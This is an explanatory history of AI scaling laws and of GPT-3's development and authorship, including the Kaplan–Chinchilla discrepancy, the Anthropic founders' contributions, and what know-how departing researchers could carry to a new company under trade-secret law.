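Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the two rules against each other with a budget of 10^21 FLOP. The optimal model had about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' rule and about 2.9 billion under DeepMind's. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same proportions and the same compute, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

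The better-known test was much larger. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Some of Chinchilla's advantage came from an improved training algorithm, and DeepMind had only these two runs to compare at that scale. The small test is less impressive but a cleaner comparison, since it changed little besides the size, and the two tests together make a convincing case.

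Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the usual rule of thumb. Applied to GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, it gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so N = √(3.14 × 10^23 / 120), or about 51 billion parameters, with about 1 trillion tokens.

| Split of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 300–500 billion | 100–170 billion | 0.2–0.5 |
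| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

The range in the top row comes from different assumptions about batch size. Following Kaplan and colleagues' rule literally would have meant training a much larger model than GPT-3 on much less text. OpenAI chose a model size and amount of text between those given by the rule and those given by the later correction, but still far from the correction.

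Other laboratories picked up the mistake from OpenAI's published papers. AI21 Labs' 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 was trained on 300 billion tokens, as was Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model was trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to Kaplan and colleagues' paper and GPT-3's training set-up.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrected version of DeepMind's formula, which allows a rough estimate of how much compute the mistake wasted. GPT-3's split gives a loss of about 2.01, and the best split of the same compute gives about 1.99. With the best split, OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss using about 40% less compute. These figures assume DeepMind's text and tokens, so they are only illustrative for GPT-3. The mistake probably wasted more compute after training, because a model with 175 billion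 parameters needs more than three times as much computation to produce each word as one with 51 billion, the size given by the best split.

The allocation rule was wrong, but it didn't ruin GPT-3. It would have done more harm at larger scales, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the ratio of recommended to optimal model size by 1.7.

### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the problem was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, but researchers who tested this explanation in 2024 found that it accounted for very little. The explanation was still reasonable. Researchers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and a model improves a good deal as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule long enough for about 130 billion tokens and measured the losses for shorter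 training partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the model looks worse than it would if the schedule had ended there. That would make training on less text look less effective than it was.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues' leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, which has about 0.4 million parameters outside the embeddings and 6.6 million inside them, so their count ignores 94% of the model. They also trained a model with GPT-2's 48 layers and a width of 1,600, for which the count ignores only about 5%. The count therefore exaggerates the growth from the small model to the large one, which has about 220 times as many parameters in total but about 3,750 times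 as many outside the embeddings.

To test this, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula, in which model size and data grow about equally, to simulate the small models in the OpenAI study. When they counted parameters the way Kaplan and colleagues had, the exponent for model size came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

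Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more laborious route. They approximated the original set-up, reproduced its result, and then removed the suspected flaws one at a time, with more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Change to the set-up | Exponent for model size |
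|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, along with the embeddings, which understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and up to 90% for the smallest. They also used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, the best point to stop training came before the warm-up had finished. Those models needed extra text to get past it, so they seemed to need more data than they did.

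DeepMind had the right rule but was wrong about why OpenAI had missed it. DeepMind suspected that OpenAI had erred by not matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, but doing so moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate, so the schedule wasn't necessary.

Both 2024 papers find that the counting was the largest single cause of the discrepancy. They seem to disagree about how much it matters because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues reported a raw exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 using their theory of batch sizes. Pearce and Song explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.50, while Porian and colleagues explain the full gap between 0.88 and 0.50.

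Porian and colleagues also cast some doubt on earlier work by the same OpenAI group. McCandlish and colleagues' theory implies that any batch below a critical size uses compute efficiently, but Porian's team found that results got worse both below and above a best size. They suggest that further tuning might remove the conflict. They also point out that Henighan and colleagues' study of images and video shared the faults in counting and warm-up. Some of the same errors could therefore have produced both its exponents and the original ones, so the agreement between them was weaker support for the original findings than it had seemed.

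Readers in 2020 could not easily have found these faults by checking the paper's reasoning. Each fault matters less as models grow, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the computation, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and the settings need less careful tuning. The team went wrong by extrapolating from models small enough for these details to matter. Kaplan and colleagues had listed related weaknesses themselves, including that they might have failed to tune some important setting and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

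DeepMind's paper contained an error too. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team's two other estimates gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained with about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. They also found that the margins of error in DeepMind's paper were so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the error occurred because the fitting program had stopped too early. The correction strengthened the paper's main conclusion, because all three estimates now agreed.

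### How researchers regard the laws now

The broad findings of 2020 have held up better than the allocation rule. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a power law, and they agreed that a laboratory with a fixed computing budget should stop training a large model well before it has finished improving, though much later than the 2020 rule implied. The finding that shape hardly matters applies to ordinary transformers and may not extend to other designs. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined models whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and found that the ratio of width to depth did affect their performance.

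The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less fundamental than its fame suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out where it comes from. In DeepMind's formula, the best ratio stays constant as budgets grow only if α and β, the exponents for size and data, are equal. The ratio is then

D / N = (B / A)^(1/α).

With α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Both conditions roughly hold in the fitted data, but neural network theory doesn't require them to. If β were somewhat smaller than α, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise as compute increased.

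The ratio may also depend on the text. Researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that higher-quality data favoured larger models and fewer tokens. Porian and colleagues tested one of the same datasets and did not find this effect. They think repeating the data might have caused it. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) sensibly concludes that the exact exponent is not universal, and that the lasting lesson is to balance model size and data.

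Many developers now deliberately exceed the 20-to-1 ratio. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a small model beyond the ratio costs more than necessary, but makes each answer cheaper to produce, which saves money overall with enough users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this overtraining and puts GPT-3 at the opposite extreme, as a very large model trained on comparatively little text.

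There is still no accepted explanation of why the curves are so smooth. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a July 2026 survey of deep-learning theory, Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarize what happens "without giving a complete causal mechanism". Researchers have proposed mechanisms that work in simplified models, but a laboratory still has to train and measure a series of smaller models to learn how its next one will scale.

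## Who built GPT-3?

The scaling-law measurements gave OpenAI a forecast for a model far larger than GPT-2, and GPT-3 tested that forecast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) described the model. Six of the paper's 31 authors became Anthropic founders: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Two more, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan, moved to Anthropic in its first year. The founders directed the project, ran most of the pre-training experiments and predicted that a model that large would be worth building. They contributed much less to the computing clusters and low-level code that made the training run possible.

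### The decision to build it

Dario Amodei believed in scale before anyone at OpenAI had measured its effect on language models. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. 龙 describes the essay in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn of Kevin Roose's reporting in *The Atlantic*, and writes that it pushed OpenAI directly towards large language models. That overstates the essay's influence, because predicting text wasn't shown to be a good thing to scale until Radford's work on GPT-1 in 2018.

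In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates a somewhat larger version of GPT-2. Gates was reportedly the last senior figure at Microsoft to doubt the planned investment in OpenAI, and the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

Amodei proposed a much bigger jump, training a single language model on all ten thousand V100s at once in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to supply. V100s were then Nvidia's best chips for training neural networks. Researchers at the time called a model large if it trained on a few dozen chips.

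Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some argued for smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But Sutskever wanted to see how far transformers would scale, Brockman wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman wanted the biggest bet available. Amodei distrusted two of these men, but their support helped him get the model he wanted.

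This account of the decision comes from one journalist's reporting, which gives stronger evidence of what Amodei asked for than of what he received. Brown and colleagues write that they trained every version of GPT-3 on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster" provided by Microsoft, so the team may never have had all ten thousand chips. The team didn't need the chips for long. A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion half-precision operations per second. At a third of that speed, ten thousand V100s would finish GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations in about nine days, and five thousand would take under three weeks.

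A half share would also fit a Big Technology profile, which said that 50% to 60% of OpenAI's compute went to Amodei for the project. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the profile, gives no source for the figure. He interviewed Amodei and many of his colleagues and competitors, so it may well have come from someone who knew, but it is safer to treat it as a rough indication that GPT-3 took priority over everything else at OpenAI.

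The smaller steps that the colleagues wanted would have added little to the cost. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which together used only about 14% as much compute as the largest. It could have trained the 13-billion-parameter model first and studied it for some months. The main drawback would have been the delay, which mattered to Amodei.

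### Scale fast, hold back the release

OpenAI had just warned the public that people could misuse GPT-2, so it needed a reason to build a model a hundred times larger. Amodei reportedly argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. The first laboratory to build such a model would have time to study it and make it safer before a less careful developer had one. Amodei had no interest in a modest increase because, by this reasoning, a larger one would give OpenAI a longer lead.

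The argument depends on other developers working toward the same result, since otherwise there is no race, and on the leader keeping its lead. OpenAI gave up much of its lead by publishing the network's dimensions, the mixture of training data, the learning rates and the results in the GPT-3 paper. Anyone with enough chips could see that the idea worked and roughly how to copy it. OpenAI didn't release the trained model, but it began selling access to it within weeks.

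Amodei shares responsibility for publishing the GPT-3 paper, since he helped write it. Publishing it contrasts with his habits inside OpenAI, where 凤凰网 reports that he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. He was less responsible for selling access to the model, because he had no final say over releases.

Amodei had little control over the early release of GPT-3, judging by his complaints about it. During the private test, according to 龙, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers and received one. He later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had never mentioned. In 2020 Altman also met the rapper Kanye West and suggested letting him into the test, but Clark, the policy director, stopped it. When Amodei negotiated over whether to stay at OpenAI, he asked for the safety team to have a veto over new products, expecting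 Altman to refuse.

These stories come from a Chinese summary of an American article, and the one about the lists is Amodei's side of a quarrel. They do suggest that he was sincere about the second half of his plan. But he had led the first half, which by his own argument increased the danger, before he secured any power over the second half, which was supposed to contain it.

### The model

GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but is far larger. It has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, twice as many layers as GPT-2, and each layer is almost eight times as wide. It can take in 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2. In alternate layers, each token draws only on nearby tokens, which reduces computation. OpenAI researchers had developed this technique for an earlier model called the Sparse Transformer.

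Size was the main engineering problem. At 16 bits each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 GPU has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times that much memory, because it also has to store the gradient for each parameter and running averages of past gradients.

The team therefore spread the model over many chips, a technique called model parallelism. Within a layer, several chips split each large matrix multiplication, while different groups of chips held different layers and passed their results along. Every exchange between chips takes time, so the team chose the network's exact dimensions partly to keep the chips evenly loaded. It was free to do this because Kaplan and colleagues had found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss.

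The team also used McCandlish's earlier work on batch sizes. They measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to choose the batch size, which reached 3.2 million tokens for the largest model.

### The data

GPT-2's dataset was far too small for this model, and the raw web scrape that Radford had rejected in 2019 was still full of junk. Mann and Radford filtered it. They trained a simple classifier to tell pages in the scrape, Common Crawl, from text in collections they trusted, including WebText, Wikipedia and books. The classifier gave each document a score s between 0 and 1, with a higher score for documents that resembled the trusted text. A random draw then decided whether to keep the document. The published rule works out to a probability of

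P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9.

A document with a perfect score always stays. One that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of staying, one that scores 0.5 has less than a 3% chance, and one that scores 0 has about a 1 in 500 chance. Unlike a plain cut-off, the random draw lets in a few pages that look unlike Wikipedia or anything Reddit users link to. The team also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by about 10% on average. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

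| Source | Share of training text | Times read | Size in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Second book collection | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| First book collection | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

The team trained GPT-3 on a total of 300 billion tokens, repeating the best sources two or three times and using no more than half of the filtered web text.

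The team could not fix a mistake in GPT-3's training data because training the model again would have cost too much. It had tried to delete any training text that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, but a bug made the program skip long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues found the bug after training, so they dropped several tests that the model had almost entirely seen and checked the rest by scoring the unseen questions separately. The bug evidently made little difference on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word. Although 43% of the passages overlapped with the training data, GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the others and 86.4% overall.

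### What GPT-3 could do

The loss kept falling along nearly the same curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, as Kaplan and McCandlish had expected. The model's abilities were more surprising.

In few-shot learning, a user puts some solved examples of a task into the prompt, followed by a new case. The model continues the text without any change to its parameters. GPT-3's prompts usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. The table compares GPT-3's results on some of the tests with the best results the team knew of from other systems, most of them fine-tuned for the task.

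| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA: questions about a document | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Translation, French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Translation, English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
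| Natural Questions: detailed facts | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC: word meaning in two sentences | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The TriviaQA result is impressive because the rival system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. The French result needs more caution, because the team suspected that better translation systems existed than the ones it had found, and because GPT-3 was much worse at translating out of English, which made up 93% of its training text. Still, fifteen months earlier, GPT-2's translations into French had been slightly worse than word-by-word substitution.

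Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. Given several examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right about half the time and less than 10% of anything harder. Anyone judging the project by that smaller model might reasonably have stopped. To check for memorization, the team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

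Amodei had been fairly restrained about GPT-2 in public. But he told the *New York Times* that GPT-3 had "this emergent quality" and could recognize a pattern and complete it, according to Big Technology.

Brown and colleagues said it was an open question whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its examples or only recognizes one from its training. Their best evidence for learning came from artificial puzzles. In one, they inserted a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Web pages rarely contain such puzzles, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Translations are common on the web, so recognition could explain GPT-3's results on translation.

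GPT-3's weakest result was on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The team tried several ways of phrasing the question, and none of them worked well. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. ANLI's makers chose questions that language models would get wrong. Guessing would score 33%, and GPT-3 scored 37%, 34% and 40% on the test's three rounds. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

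Both tests require comparing two pieces of text, and GPT-3 was weak at most tasks of this kind. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests that includes WiC. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a 2018 Google model about five hundred times smaller, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

GPT-3 was much better at writing convincingly. Askell and Girish Sastry ran an experiment in which about 80 Americans per model tried to distinguish short news articles by journalists from articles that a model had written under the same headlines. Participants were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time with GPT-3, hardly better than chance. The most convincing fake was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgements on it were correct.

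### The contribution statement

The GPT-3 paper ends with a list of who did what, and the last line reads "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." The table sorts the list by task and by where people went next. It includes Mann as a founder. 李 also counts him as one in *毛绒玩具当“顾问”？*, a Wallstreetcn article about Daniela Amodei, but describes him as joining the group later.

| Task | Anthropic founders | Joined Anthropic in its first year | Others |
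|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Dario Amodei | – | Radford and Sutskever as advisers |
| Model code, training infrastructure, model parallelism | Brown, Mann, Dario Amodei | – | Dhariwal, Ryder, Ziegler, Wu, Child, Chen |
| Pre-training experiments | Brown, Dario Amodei, Mann | – | Ryder; Ramesh on numerical precision |
| Training data | Mann | – | Radford |
| Test tasks and software to run them | Mann, Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown | Henighan | Subbiah, Sastry, Neelakantan, Shyam |
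| Scaling predictions and analysis | Kaplan, McCandlish | Henighan | – |
| Chip-level code, sparse attention | – | – | Gray, Child |
| Computing clusters | – | – | Chess, Winter, Sigler, Hesse, Litwin, Berner |
| Human evaluation, policy analysis | Clark | Askell | Sastry, Agarwal, Herbert-Voss, Krueger |

Most of the people in the last column stayed at OpenAI for years, including Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Nick Ryder, Prafulla Dhariwal and Scott Gray. Mark Chen later became OpenAI's chief research officer. A few went elsewhere, including Rewon Child, who was working at Google by 2022.

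According to the list, Amodei did far more practical work on GPT-3 than he seems to have done on GPT-2. He helped write the large-scale training code, run the pre-training experiments and build the tests, and he directed the whole project. Brown is named first in the entries for code and pre-training. His name also comes first on the paper, though he, Mann, Ryder and Melanie Subbiah are equal first authors.

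Mann worked on more parts of the project than his later reputation suggests. He appears in five lines of the paper's contributions section, as often as Amodei and McCandlish, and nobody appears in more. Anthropic's prospectus left him out of the group of controlling founders six years later, but not because he had done less on GPT-3.

Of the six founders credited on the GPT-3 paper, five built or tested the model, and Clark led the work on its ethical effects, which covered bias, the human tests and possible misuse. His group found, for example, that GPT-3 used words about appearance more often for women than for men, and that it associated Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions.

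### The dispute over credit

Researchers write their own contribution statements, and Amodei was one of the ten people who wrote this paper. He also cared a great deal about recognition. Altman tried to settle grievances over publicity with him in November 2019. To Vima reports that Amodei was also annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, since Amodei thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. The line about designing and leading the research appeared six months after Altman promised Amodei equal publicity, and could partly be a result of that promise.

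The statement is only partly free of the later rivalry, even though everyone on it still worked for OpenAI. Amodei had thought about leaving for DeepMind in 2019, and 龙 writes that Kaplan responded by suggesting they take the safety-minded staff and start their own company. Some of the authors therefore had reason to care how their work would look to outsiders.

Even so, the line about Amodei is probably accurate. The paper has thirty other authors, including Sutskever, who was chief scientist, and Radford, whose method the project was scaling up. Both were in a position to object. OpenAI published the statement under its own name when its leaders were barely on speaking terms with Amodei and had little reason to flatter him. Kantrowitz, writing about the project five years later, also says Amodei was in charge.

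Who first had the idea of a giant language model is harder to settle, because the statement credits several people. Radford "originally demonstrated few-shot learning occurs in language models". Sutskever was "an early advocate" of scaling up generative models. Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains". These claims are compatible. Sutskever and Amodei believed in scale early, Radford found an ability worth scaling, and Kaplan and McCandlish quantified the expected gains. Amodei's particular contribution was to insist on building the model immediately and at full size, and then to run the project.

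A list of research tasks also leaves out people whose work was not research. Daniela Amodei, who had led the language project with Radford, and Altman, who had secured Microsoft's money, appear nowhere in the paper, including the acknowledgements. Brockman, whom the Amodeis had kept off the language project, is thanked for helping to run evaluations. David Luan, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, is thanked for "initial support in scaling up this project", which may have involved a lot of work.

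### The work of people who stayed

The founders' share of the work varied widely between parts of GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan, who all left, did all of the work that the statement lists under scaling predictions. Mann, who also left, split the data work evenly with Radford, who didn't leave.

More people worked on the training software. Brown, Mann and Amodei were three of the seven people who implemented the large-scale models, building on earlier work. Dhariwal had written an early version of the code and worked out how to save memory by training entirely with 16-bit numbers. Very small gradients round to zero in this format, so engineers multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. Aditya Ramesh tested ways of doing this. Child and Chen wrote an early version of the model parallelism.

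The founders have no credits for hardware-level work. Gray wrote fast kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. A kernel that runs a third faster can save days on a run of this size, and few people can write good ones. Six other engineers tuned the clusters to run the largest models. Brown and colleagues also thank OpenAI's entire infrastructure and supercomputing teams for making training at this scale possible. Nobody with a kernel or cluster credit on the paper moved to Anthropic in its first year, so the company had to find that expertise elsewhere or develop it.

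Apart from Ramesh's tests of numerical precision, four people ran GPT-3's pre-training experiments. By January 2021, Ryder was the only one of the four still at OpenAI.

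## What knowledge could the founders take with them, and what stayed at OpenAI?

When Brown, Mann and Dario Amodei left for Anthropic, GPT-3 itself stayed at OpenAI, but they could take what they remembered about training it. The value of that knowledge depended on how much the published papers left out.

Codified knowledge has been put into words, symbols or code, so people can share it in a document or a file. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this distinction from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, sociologists who studied how people learn to design nuclear weapons. Some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been yet, and an employee who leaves with it loses the advantage once a paper explains it.

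### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known case of tacit knowledge in science is the building of a type of gas laser. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory first ran the TEA laser, which produces powerful pulses from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. The laboratory announced it two years later. The laser was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories.

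Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there were plenty of articles. Laboratories succeeded after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser, or after someone moved between the two. Four of the 12 links through which the technique spread involved a long-term move. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

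Collins later explained one common failure in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire resists the sudden surge of current that the laser needs. People who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. The diagram correctly showed that the two parts were connected, but not how short the wire had to be. Often the original builders didn't know which details mattered either, so they could not have written them all down.

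Knowing what not to bother with was also valuable. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Kaplan and colleagues published knowledge of this kind when they reported that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss.

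Language models are easier to replicate than lasers in some ways and harder in others. A copied program runs the same everywhere, and a team can practise on small models before it trains a large one. But a failed laser cost a couple of thousand pounds, whereas Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million. Few laboratories could afford to learn from failed runs at that price.

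### What happens when experts change firms

Management researchers have studied the same problem with larger samples. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarizes earlier findings on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed rivals. Founding a company transfers know-how more readily than hiring does, because founders don't have to persuade an existing organisation to listen.

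Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied computer disk drive makers between 1977 and 1997. Forty of the new companies had founders who had just left an existing manufacturer, usually in groups of two or three. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 1 by how close the storage density of its drives came to the best on the market. Only 4 of the 40 started with a lower score than the company their founders had left. The 40 also survived longer than other new companies.

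Part of this result comes from the scoring, which averages over all the sizes of drive a company makes and so favours a new firm with one modern product over a parent with a long catalogue. The inheritance was also modest. After adjustment for age, sales and market conditions, a parent that scored 0.1 higher tended to have offspring that scored only about 0.015 higher. Founders carried some know-how with them, but most of the differences between the new firms had other causes.

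How well people perform after changing employers seems to depend heavily on whether they move alone. *Can They Take It With Them?* looked at star security analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Those who changed employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years afterwards. The decline was steepest for analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker firm, while those who brought teammates showed no significant decline. Anthropic's founders had the advantage of moving as a team, but their new company had no computers, code or data yet.

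*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides the closest evidence on AI itself. It uses 460 million job records to follow AI workers between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested heavily in AI, and the benefit was two to three times larger than for conventional information technology. The benefit was much larger when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, apparently because those workers had done a wider range of jobs.

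Mann and Amodei, who each worked on many parts of GPT-3, fit that description. But most firms in the sample used AI rather than developing it, and raising productivity at a retailer or a bank is quite different from training a leading language model.

### What the law allowed

OpenAI could not stop its staff from starting a competitor. It is based in San Francisco, and the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2019), the version in force when the founders left, voids contracts that stop someone from practising a lawful trade, with a few exceptions. The Supreme Court of California's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008) applied this to agreements that bar employees from competing after they leave. The court also rejected an exception that federal judges had allowed for narrow restrictions, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *California Supreme Court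 Expands Rights of Departing Employees*. Legislators have since written the ruling into the statute, and the current *Business and Professions Code section 16600* describes that addition as a statement of existing law.

Trade secrets are the main limit on what the founders could take with them. A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and a former employee who uses one can be liable even without copying a file. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists code, model architectures, training data and optimization methods among the secrets of AI companies. Employees can take their general skills with them, but in AI these are hard to separate from trade secrets. A remembered learning rate, for example, could be a company's secret or ordinary professional experience.

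xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce such claims against a new employer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its engineers to get confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she also found xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew an xAI engineer might have disclosed secrets. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler says that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing its trade secrets.

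That ruling came five years after January 2021, so it couldn't have guided anyone at the time, and a company whose founders knew the secrets themselves would have found it harder to plead ignorance. But OpenAI didn't sue when the group left, and the founders were free to use anything they had learned that wasn't a specific secret.

### An inventory for January 2021

| Knowledge or resource | Where it was | What Anthropic could do |
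|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's dimensions, learning rates, batch sizes and mixture of data | Published | Use it, like anyone else |
| Scaling laws, gradient noise scale, learning from human preferences | Published | Use them, like anyone else |
| GPT-3's parameters | OpenAI | Train a new model |
| Training code and fast chip-level programs | Mostly OpenAI | Write new ones, with help from public tools |
| Filtered training text | OpenAI | Filter public web pages again |
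| Computing cluster | Microsoft, for OpenAI's use | Rent chips |
| Records of unpublished experiments | OpenAI | Rely on memory |
| Debugging large runs, choosing settings, judging experiments | People at both companies | Use it immediately |
| Confidence in scaling | People at both companies | Use it immediately |

Most of the founders' advantage was in the last three rows.

Debugging is the clearest example. During a large training run, the loss sometimes jumps. The cause could be a learning rate that is too high, a batch of garbled text, a faulty chip or a number too large for the 16-bit format. The engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy of the model and continue with different settings, or stop and search for a bug. If a run cost as much as GPT-3's, abandoning it a third of the way through would waste about $4 million. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, its next numbered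 model, include an entry for "training run babysitting".

Some of the knowledge needed to choose training settings was public. The GPT-3 paper gives the learning rate and batch size for all eight models, so a competitor could copy them. A competitor training a model of a different size, or using different chips, still had to judge how far to depart from those values, and the paper doesn't list the values that failed.

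Knowledge of unpublished failures was probably the most financially valuable knowledge the founders could take, worth more than the recipe for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including preliminary experiments and trial and error, and that the final run cost a quarter of that. Someone who remembered how the experiments had turned out could skip many of them. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from $15 million to $130 million.

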